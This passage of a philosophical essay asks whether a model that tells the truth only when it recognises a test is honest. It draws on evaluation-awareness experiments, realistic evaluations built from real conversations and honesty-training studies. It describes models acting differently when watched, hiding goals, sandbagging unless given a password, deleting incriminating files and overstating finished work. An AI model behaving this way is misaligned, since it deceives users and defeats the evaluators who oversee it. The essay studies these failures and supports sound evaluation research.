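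The random changes address part of this objection, because they would also have made the model lie if any disturbance of that size did. They don't rule out the possibility that the weakened direction represents both being in a test and something else, such as respect for rules. Weakening it would then make the model less scrupulous whether or not it had recognised a test. Anthropic admits that it cannot rule this out, but thinks it unlikely because its prompts and feature labels don't refer to good or bad behaviour. That is only modest reassurance, because the model learned from human writing, in which people presumably behave better when someone is checking, so it may link being tested with good behaviour anyway.

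Individual answers support different explanations. In one scenario, the altered Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without an intervention. Anthropic says the intervention may have damaged its reasoning. In another scenario, the altered model clearly hadn't lost track of the company's policy, since it wrote that using certain data would violate the policy and then used the data anyway.

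Better evidence comes from answers produced without an intervention. Anthropic had an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 answer each of 100 prompts ten times, then excluded the answers that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four of the features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. An intervention cannot have created this link, but the link was weak and could reflect other differences between the prompts.

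The financial scenarios are also evidence against the broadest version of the objection. If the intervention had made Sonnet 4.5 generally willing to misbehave, it should have produced some misconduct in those scenarios, and it produced none. The intervention could still create misconduct only in certain situations.

Researchers can also try the method on models whose dispositions they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. If weakening such a model's ability to recognize evaluations failed to expose the difference, researchers would have reason to distrust the method when it finds nothing in other models. To find out whether the method creates lies, they would need a model they knew to be honest, and it is hard to see how they could know that without already having a reliable test.

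A partial substitute is to ask the same model questions that give it no reason to lie. If weakening its recognition of tests produces as many false answers to these questions as to the others, the tester should suspect that she has damaged the model. If the false answers appear only where lying would help the model reach some goal, it is more plausible that she has uncovered a disposition it already had. Even then, she might have created a disposition to lie when it helps. No single control rules this out, but it is less likely if several directions, found in different ways, give the same result.

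### Tests made from real conversations

The objection doesn't arise if the tester changes the test instead of the model. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They cut each conversation short and have a new model continue it, as OpenAI did with its staff's programming tasks. The new model's input is then the same as in ordinary use, except that an older model wrote the earlier replies.

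To find out whether the simulated conversations still looked like tests, the researchers gave the finished transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2. The copies classified 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of conversations from real use and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations. The model that wrote the replies mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in 0.007% of the simulated conversations, 0.018% of the real ones, and 26.8% of tests for scheming. By these measures, the simulated conversations were about as unlikely to be taken for tests as real ones were.

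OpenAI could then check its forecasts after it released a model. The rates of some kinds of misconduct rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Of the 13 such changes where a comparison was possible, the method predicted the right direction for 12, while tests made from deliberately difficult prompts predicted it for 7. But the method's forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were, on average, no better than assuming that each kind of misconduct would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

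The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a kind of dishonesty called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 replies, and OpenAI later found 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real one. A gap between tests and real use therefore doesn't by itself show that a model recognised the test and hid its bad habit.

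These tests are better at measuring misconduct in general than at measuring honesty. Most conversations give a model little reason to lie, and detecting rare failures takes enormous samples. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. The same automated graders are also used for both the forecast and the later check. If they miss a lie in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the lie was never counted.

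A tester could combine realism with a reason to lie. She might start from real conversations in which a shop's instructions to the model mention sales targets, and have the customer ask about a known fault in the product. She would then add an obvious sign of a test to half the conversations. If the model lied more often in the unmarked half, that would be evidence that the sign had suppressed lying, obtained without altering the model's internal activity. She would still have to use several different signs, because a formal note about testing might affect the model by being formal rather than by mentioning a test.

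Anthropic also relied on realism when Claude Opus 4.8 seemed too aware of tests. According to thezvi, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic tried it out inside the company and in simulated environments that Anthropic believed the model could not distinguish from real use. The results were good, but how convincing they are depends on how well supported that belief is.

### Getting dishonest models to tell the truth

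A tester who finds that a model lies may still not know what the truth is, especially if the lie concerns the model's own goals. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, looked for ways to make such a model honest. To keep the problem realistic, they did not let their techniques use any knowledge of the correct answers in the cases they were testing. They used five cases:

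| Case | How the model comes to give false answers |
|---|---|
| MASK | The prompt gives Claude Sonnet 3.7 a role that puts pressure on it to lie. |
| Harm pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 chooses a wrong answer when the user reveals a harmful purpose. |
| Password lock | Training makes Sonnet 3.7 do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. |
| Secret constraint | Training makes Sonnet 3.7 follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them. |
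| Hidden goal | Training makes Claude Haiku 3.5 pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. |

On average, the models answered honestly 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues then trained them on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception about unrelated topics. In one example, an assistant for drivers admits that it was instructed to play down serious faults. The training raised the average to 52%, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65%.

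Three of the five models had learned to lie through special training, and any further training might have undone this. Wang and colleagues therefore trained some models on code and ordinary web text as a control. The honesty training clearly had a greater effect. Since it did not teach the models the relevant facts, the improvement also suggests that they already had this information when they gave false answers.

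The password case most resembles a model that is honest only in tests, because the password acts as the sign of a test. A tester who always included it would see the model's best performance. Without the password, the best technique recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance, so a tester might uncover some of what a model is hiding even if she doesn't know which sign it responds to. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues are less sure that the wrong answers in this case are lies.

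Adding random noise to a model's activity generally didn't make it more honest, but it worked extremely well on the password-locked model. This makes random changes harder to use as a control. If a random change makes a model lie slightly more, it may have damaged the model or disrupted whatever was stopping the lies. Subtracting the whole 3% in the invented example might therefore remove some of the effect the tester is looking for.

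Honesty training doesn't show that the original model was honest, because its purpose is to create a disposition by changing the weights. The new model's answers are still useful evidence of information the original contained. When Wang and colleagues asked the model with a hidden goal about itself, it answered honestly 36% of the time after honesty training, compared with 10% with prompting alone. Some of its confessions were detailed and accurate.

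But a model can also confess to things it has not done, so a tester who takes every confession as proof will accuse honest models too. When the researchers had the password-locked model write the user's next message in its conversations, it called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones.

Wang and colleagues also quoted models' earlier statements back to them and asked them to judge whether the statements were false. The models' judgments separated lies from true statements with an average AUROC of 0.82. A model with honesty training and a suitable prompt reached 0.88. Probes of the models' internal activity did badly in early trials, and the researchers stopped working on them.

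### Do models trained to lie resemble dishonest people?

Asking worked surprisingly well. A person who had lied to an employer would be unlikely to point out the lies when shown a transcript of the conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest that coherent deception, in which a model keeps up its lies across different situations, may not arise easily by default. They add that they did not try hard to build models that would lie coherently.

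Some researchers argued in 2026 that this is a general difference between models and people. Models exaggerate what they have done and claim to have finished work that they haven't. When caught, they tend to apologise and later do it again, whereas a dishonest person would probably become defensive or try to cover it up. The researchers also trained models on false conclusions that the models themselves had reached. In most cases, this changed their behaviour elsewhere about as much as training on true conclusions did. Even when a model's internal activity seemed to mark a conclusion as false, the training caused only weak dishonesty on unrelated questions. The researchers suspect that a general disposition to deceive needs more than false statements, perhaps including lasting private information and repeated success at hiding it.

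The insecure-code experiments are evidence against the argument, since narrow training had wide effects in them. The argument also covers only the methods and models tried so far, and a model that spent months on tasks that rewarded concealment might turn out differently.

If the argument is right, a technique that works on artificial liars may fail on a model that has learned to deceive for its own purposes, because the two can lie for different reasons. A model trained to deny one fact may still admit it when the question takes a different form, but a model whose goal was to keep people believing the lie would have a reason to lie again when the tester quoted its own words back to it.

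## Is a model that is truthful only when it recognises a test an honest model?

Suppose the experiments have all worked, and a tester knows exactly how one heater assistant, the test-wise model, behaves. It says what it believes when it recognises a test, but when it thinks a question comes from a customer, it lies whenever a lie would help make the sale. Most people would say it isn't honest, and most accounts of dispositions can support them. It is harder to say whether the model is still disposed to lie while it is telling a tester the truth.

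The shop's filter was outside the model, so it was easy to say that the truthful replies weren't the model's doing. Here, though, the model itself recognises the test. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether a fink, mask or mimic can be intrinsic, meaning part of the thing whose disposition it interferes with.

### The enchanted glass and the man who can drink milk

Sungho Choi's case against intrinsic finks grew out of the question of whether being triangular is a disposition. It doesn't seem to be one, but D. H. Mellor pointed out in 1974 that anyone who correctly counted a triangle's corners would get three, which looks much like the conditional for fragility. In his reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi imagines a triangle with an intrinsic property that would turn it into a rectangle as soon as anyone started counting. The count would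 come to four, even though the shape is clearly a triangle while nobody is counting.

In Choi's view, a glass built the same way isn't fragile. So a thing can't have a disposition along with an internal mechanism for removing it. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, suggests that this distinguishes dispositions from properties such as shape, which a thing can have along with such a mechanism.

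Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, make a similar point by changing Lewis's story about the sorcerer. Instead of standing guard, he enchants the glass to lose its fragile structure by itself when something hits it. They think he has made the glass tough by adding something to it, without changing its molecules.

Their example from digestion is more persuasive. Joon's body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk, so he adds lactase to his milky drinks. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme is an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase. Nobody would say that Jim is also lactose intolerant but carries an antidote inside him. The enzyme does the same work in both men and differs only in where it comes from.

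This is probably the strongest argument against intrinsic masks, because it involves no magic and hardly anyone is unsure what to say about Jim. If it carries over to language models, the shop's filter was like Joon's enzyme, and the test-wise model's recognition is like Jim's. The model would then have no disposition to lie, so its recognition would not be masking one.

But the argument applies only in part to the test-wise model. Jim makes lactase whenever he drinks milk, and the enchanted glass would survive any blow. The test-wise model holds back its lies only when it sees signs of a test, so it is more like a man who makes lactase only at the doctor's surgery. We would call him lactose intolerant, however well he digested milk there. Someone who rejects intrinsic masks can agree, because the trigger, being at the surgery, is outside the man. Signs of a test are also outside the model,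 and a tester can remove them without changing the model.

### What does removing a safeguard add?

Several philosophers, including Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara, Anthony Everett and Lauren Ashwell, argue that finks or masks can be intrinsic. Clarke imagines a strong man who acquires an internal property that saps his strength only when he touches something heavy. He has the same muscles as other strong people, and Clarke thinks he is strong until he touches the weight.

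The best argument on this side concerns what happens when someone removes the safeguard. Suppose a robot carries a lethal electric charge but disconnects its own battery whenever a person touches it. If an engineer removes the part that disconnects the battery, the robot will kill the next person who touches it. She has added nothing, so if the robot wasn't disposed to electrocute people before, it is hard to see where the disposition came from. It seems simpler to say that the robot had the disposition all along, and that this was why it needed a safeguard.

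A critic can answer that sawing a leg off a table also adds nothing to it, but makes a stable table unstable, and nobody thinks the table was unstable all along. Removing a part can change what the remaining parts do together. The same dispute came up over experiments that weaken a model's recognition of tests. Any lies that then appear had their basis in the model already if it is more like the robot, but not necessarily if it is more like the table.

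*Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle 2015) sets out Choi's main reply to the defenders, which is that their reasoning would also support absurd conclusions. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust. It doesn't rust, because the first oxidation covers it with a dense layer of oxide that prevents more. If the strong man is strong because he has a strong man's muscles, then aluminium should be disposed to rust, with its own oxide masking the disposition. By similar reasoning, a healthy bird should be disposed to fall out of the sky, because it has weight. Choi asks the defenders for a principled way to avoid both conclusions.

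Fara answers that an intrinsic mask must be temporary. According to Handfield and Bird, he gives the example of a man who gets a stomach ache from lemons but has just drunk some milk, which will protect him for an hour or so. Fara says the man is still disposed to get the stomach ache, but would lose the disposition if surgeons permanently altered his digestion. Handfield and Bird doubt that milk lining the stomach is intrinsic to the man, just as an occupant isn't an intrinsic feature of an office. But they are willing to accept the distinction for the sake of argument, because it still rules out permanent masks.

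Fara's distinction gives different results depending on whether we attribute the disposition to the running model or to its weights. Recognising a particular test is a passing state of the running model, so it could mask a disposition to lie. The ability to recognise tests is a lasting feature of the weights. If that ability always prevented lies in tests, the weights would have no disposition to lie in tests, though they could still have one to lie to customers.

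### Circumstances and strength

Kittle gives Choi a more elaborate answer. He argues that a stimulus and a response don't pick out a disposition unless we also specify the circumstances. His example is a metallurgist called Ally, who sorts metal rods in a laboratory at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero. She says some of them are disposed to break when dropped. If she took the same rods home and sorted them with her kitchenware, she would say they aren't. She would be talking about two different dispositions, one for extreme cold and one for kitchens, so she wouldn't be contradicting herself or changing her mind.

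Similarly, the bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum but not in ordinary air. Saying that it is disposed both to fly and to fall in the same circumstances, though, sounds absurd.

Someone can have two opposing dispositions at once if they are weak enough. Clarke recalls breaking free during a boyhood football game, running for the goal and dropping the ball. Kittle suggests that a player might count as disposed to score if he would succeed in 30% of the relevant situations, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it 20% of the times he runs. A boy could easily have both dispositions, and one would sometimes mask the other. Kittle concludes that we should refuse to ascribe two opposing dispositions only if both are strong and the circumstances of one are the same as, or fall entirely within, those of the other.

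The test-wise model shows that Kittle's rule is too broad. Suppose recognised tests make up 5% of the occasions on which someone gives the model a reason to lie, and the model is honest in those tests but lies on every other occasion. It is then strongly disposed to lie across all these occasions, because it does so on 95% of them. It is also strongly disposed to answer honestly in recognised tests. Both statements are true, but Kittle's rule would forbid us to make both because the tests fall within the wider set of occasions. The rule should apply only when the dispositions are so strong that it is arithmetically impossible for the model to have both.

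Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, replies that Kittle has not separated the good cases from the absurd ones and that there is no evident way to do so. For the test-wise model, though, the useful part of Kittle's proposal is the point about circumstances. Someone who calls the model honest and someone who calls it dishonest may be like Ally in the laboratory and Ally in her kitchen.

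The debate has mostly concerned internal finks and masks that stop a disposition from showing, but interferers can also supply a disposition or imitate one. In *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, Choi (2019) argues that the defenders' reasons for accepting internal interferers of the first kind put them under pressure to reject those of the second. That would be awkward for anyone who wanted to say both that recognising a test masks the test-wise model's dishonesty and that it mimics honesty. If an internal process can't mimic a disposition, the model's truthfulness in tests is a genuine but narrow disposition, like those that Doris ascribes to people.

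### Disposed to lie and disposed not to

Lewis, unlike Choi, thought that a glass with such a mechanism was disposed both to break and not to break. In *Finkish Dispositions* he traced the first disposition to an internal property, B, and the second to another, B\*, which would make the glass lose B if anything struck it.

Suppose a running model starts with the aim of selling heaters and drops the aim when it recognises a test. The aim is B, and whatever makes the model drop it is B\*. When a tester asks about the faulty heater, the model is disposed to lie because of B and to answer honestly because of B\*. It tells the truth, but on Lewis's view we can still say it was disposed to lie in reply to that question.

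The result is different if the model keeps its aim during the test but holds back the lie. Lewis asks what would happen if the model got the question and kept B. This model would keep B and still tell the truth, so his analysis implies that it isn't disposed to lie to the tester. The case is like that of the packed cup, except that what prevents the response is inside the model. The result seems backwards, since a model that keeps its aim of deceiving people throughout the test looks more disposed to lie than one that drops it. For fixed weights, this awkward result is the only one available, because a prompt can't remove anything from them.

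Lewis could avoid attributing opposite dispositions to the weights by describing the stimulus more exactly. The weights are disposed to lie when someone asks a question without signs of a test, and to answer honestly when those signs are present. These dispositions aren't opposites, because they have different stimuli.

Handfield and Bird doubt that anything could be disposed both to do something and not to do it in the same conditions. But they say in a note that this is much less implausible for dispositions that work by chance. Most language models sample their answers, so there is nothing odd about one that has an 80% chance of answering a question honestly and a 20% chance of lying.

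Handfield and Bird have a more serious worry, which they call the privileging problem, from a debate about what it is to follow a rule. Suppose Saul understands addition but has a poor memory. He adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry, and gets 456 instead of 466. If he has opposite dispositions, one to answer 466 and one to answer 456, why should we say that the first shows which rule he is following and the second is only interference? C. B. Martin and John Heil suggest looking at components of the person. In a pocket calculator, for example, one might say that the processor does the adding and that the display and memory only limit it. Handfield and Bird reply that this only moves the problem, because we now need a reason to favour the processor over the processor and memory together.

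A developer could exploit the same gap by claiming that the test-wise model is really honest, as its test answers show, and that conversations with customers mask its honesty. A critic could claim just as confidently that the model is really a liar and that tests mask its dishonesty. If every internal feature can count as a mask, the model's behaviour doesn't settle who is right.

For honesty, however, the meaning of the word largely solves the problem. An honest speaker must reliably not lie, so a disposition to answer honestly isn't enough if she also has a strong disposition to lie. A calculator that shows the right sum when an inspector is present and a wrong one when a customer is paying may well contain a working adding circuit, but nobody would call it reliable. The earlier point about bribes also counts against the developer's plea. The chance of a sale brings out the model's lies,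 and a reason to lie can't count as masking honesty.

### Is someone watching part of the stimulus?

How we judge the test-wise model depends heavily on how we define the stimulus for honesty. The stimulus could be at least three things: any question the speaker has some reason to answer falsely, whether or not she thinks anyone is checking; such a question when she believes someone is checking; or such a question when she believes nobody is. The test-wise model lacks the disposition in most cases under the first definition, has it perfectly under the second, and lacks it completely under the third.

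When ordinary speakers call someone honest, they clearly don't just mean that he is honest when watched. The station clerk behaved only while his manager stood behind him, and we don't call him honest. One purpose of the word is to pick out people we can believe without checking up on them, and it couldn't do that if it also covered people who are honest only when someone is checking.

It is less clear whether "honest" applies only to unwatched behaviour. A shopkeeper who gives the right change when alone with a customer but cheats in front of her friends to impress them isn't honest either. So it seems best to count both the questions where the speaker expects a check and those where the speaker doesn't, and to give more weight to the second kind.

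The test-wise model's good answers also show little for a simpler reason. The stimulus for honesty has to include a reason to answer falsely. A model that wants to pass the test has a strong reason to tell a tester the truth, and this may outweigh anything it would gain by lying. If it does, and the stimulus requires that the model would gain more by lying than by telling the truth, a recognised test doesn't provide that stimulus. The model's answers are then like a habitual liar's statement that Paris is the capital of France. He has no reason to lie about that, so nothing has masked his dishonesty or mimicked honesty.

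This description avoids the dispute about intrinsic masks, but it doesn't fit every model that notices tests. One model might notice a test but have no preference for passing it, so its incentive to lie is unchanged. Another might think more carefully about its principles after noticing. A tester has to know how recognising the test affected the model to tell whether the test gave it the right stimulus.

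### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies five accounts to the test-wise model. Here, the stimulus is any question that gives the model some reason to lie, in a test or outside one.

| Account | Is the model honest? | Is it disposed to lie while it is in a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional analysis | In the laboratory, yes; in the shop, no | No |
| Lewis's reformed analysis | In the laboratory, it is disposed to answer honestly; in the shop, it isn't | Yes if recognition removes the basis for lying; no if recognition only blocks the lie |
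| Choi's account of ordinary words | No | Yes if signs of a test make the conditions out of the ordinary; otherwise no |
| Proportion analysis | Only if it answers honestly in a large enough share of all cases | Yes if it lies in a large enough share of all cases |
| Accounts that allow intrinsic masks | No | Yes |

The simple analysis does worst, because under it identical copies of a model can differ in honesty. To apply it, we ask what would happen in the nearest situation in which someone asks the model a suitable question. For a copy in a testing laboratory, that situation is a test the model recognises, so the copy counts as honest. For a copy in the shop, it is a customer's question, so the copy doesn't count as honest. Whether a third copy on an unused disk counts as honest depends on who is most likely to load it. Lewis's analysis has the same problem unless he includes the signs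 of a test in the stimulus.

Choi avoids it because he thinks ordinary words have ordinary conditions built into them. Kittle explains that Choi requires the response in every case where those conditions hold. Being asked questions by customers is surely an ordinary condition for a shop assistant, and the model lies when it answers them, so it does not meet Choi's requirement.

The accounts disagree more sharply about a model that always suspects a test. Suppose it also wants to sell heaters, but treats every customer as a possible tester and so tells them all the truth. This isn't far-fetched, since Anthropic has suggested that its models may wonder about tests with real users too. Someone who allows intrinsic masks will say that the model is disposed to lie and that its suspicion masks the disposition. A critic such as Choi can compare it to Jim and say that it has no such disposition,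 because its own workings always prevent the lie.

The comparison with Jim is weaker than it looks, because suspicion responds to evidence. A customer could show the model a receipt, a delivery address and a photograph of the heater in her kitchen. If that convinced it that she was real, it would lie to her. Jim doesn't stop making lactase when someone persuades him that he is unobserved. So the wary model would lie in some ordinary conversations, and a critic of intrinsic masks need not call it honest. If nothing could shake its suspicion, it would never state what it believed false, so it would meet the thin definition. Miller would still deny that it was honest, because it would be telling the truth for the wrong reason.

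### Two models that score 81%

So far the test-wise model has been implausibly consistent. Suppose instead that recognised tests make up 5% of the weighted cases in which it has a reason to lie, and that it answers honestly in 99% of them. In the other 95% of cases, it answers honestly 80% of the time. The figures are invented. On the proportion analysis, with chances averaged over the cases, its overall rate of honesty is

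H = 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.8095,

or about 81%. A tester who uses only recognised tests will report 99%.

A steady model would answer honestly 81% of the time, whether or not it recognises a test. On the proportion analysis, it is as honest as the test-wise model. Manley and Wasserman could defend this result. For every 1,000 questions of this kind from customers, the test-wise model tells about 200 lies and the steady model about 190, so a customer has almost no reason to prefer either. If honesty comes in degrees, the two models seem almost equally honest.

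But the score leaves out how the models behave when tested, which matters to everyone except the customer. A tester would find that the steady model lies about a fifth of the time and could refuse to release it, but would see the test-wise model tell the truth 99% of the time and send it to the shop. Supervision would also affect only the test-wise model. If the shop could convince it that any conversation might be a test, its lies might fall from 200 in 1,000 to about 10, while the steady model would keep lying as often as before.

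The test-wise model's score also depends on how many tests there are. If recognised tests made up half the weighted cases, H would rise to about 90% without any change in the model, while the steady model would stay at 81%. On this measure, a developer could make her model more honest just by testing it more often, which can't be right. Manley and Wasserman could reply that the weights shouldn't follow the actual number of tests, but then they face the weighting problem again and need a reason to choose 5% rather than 50%.

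The two models still look almost equal if we compare their worst cases instead of their averages, with a lowest rate of 80% for the test-wise model and 81% for the steady model. The test-wise model's rate changes by 19 percentage points when it recognises a test, while the steady model's doesn't change, and no single measure of how often a model is honest will capture that difference.

### Why not just list the rates?

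A sceptic might say that the word "honest" adds nothing once we know how often a model is truthful in each setting. If one model is truthful 99% of the time in tests it recognises and 80% elsewhere, and another is truthful 81% of the time in both, those rates already describe the difference, and philosophers seem to have nothing left to argue about. If two people agree on the rates, but one says that the first model has a masked disposition to lie and the other says that it lies only when it sees no signs of a test, they may disagree only about words.

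A list of rates doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about enchanted glasses, and it avoids the privileging problem because no rate has to be the model's true one. It also shows which conditions nobody has tried. It is more useful to a buyer than the word "honest", since she can look up the conditions most like her own. Anyone publishing test results should probably publish them as a list of rates.

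But the sceptic has only replaced one broad disposition with several narrow ones. If the 80% is just a record of past answers, it doesn't apply to questions that nobody has asked. If it is the model's chance of answering honestly the next time a customer asks, it is a claim about what the model would do, and so it describes a probabilistic disposition.

She also needs a way to decide which conditions to list, because she could divide the same answers by question length or day of the week. "Recognised test" belongs on the list because we suspect that recognition affects what the model does, and that suspicion is already a partial explanation of its behaviour.

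Most importantly, two models can have the same list for different reasons. Suppose one model lies to customers because it aims to sell heaters, and holds back when it recognises a test. Another has no such aim, but the untidy prompts that shops write draw it into playing a salesman, and tests happen to have tidier prompts. Both score 99% in tests and 80% elsewhere. If the shop dropped its sales targets but left the rest of the prompt just as untidy, the first model would probably stop lying and the second would probably carry on.

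The sceptic can add rows to the list for shops without sales targets and for tests in which a researcher has weakened the model's ability to recognise a test. Once someone has measured these rates, the list will distinguish the two models. But a developer has to decide what to try before she has the measurements, so she needs a view about what causes the lies. Saying that the first model is still disposed to lie during a test means that the cause of its lies is present while it tells the truth. That claim can be true or false of a single answer, and it can be true of one model and false of another even if their lists are identical. A sceptic who accepts this and prefers to call it a claim about causes, not dispositions, concedes very little, but she can no longer say that the rates are all there is to know.
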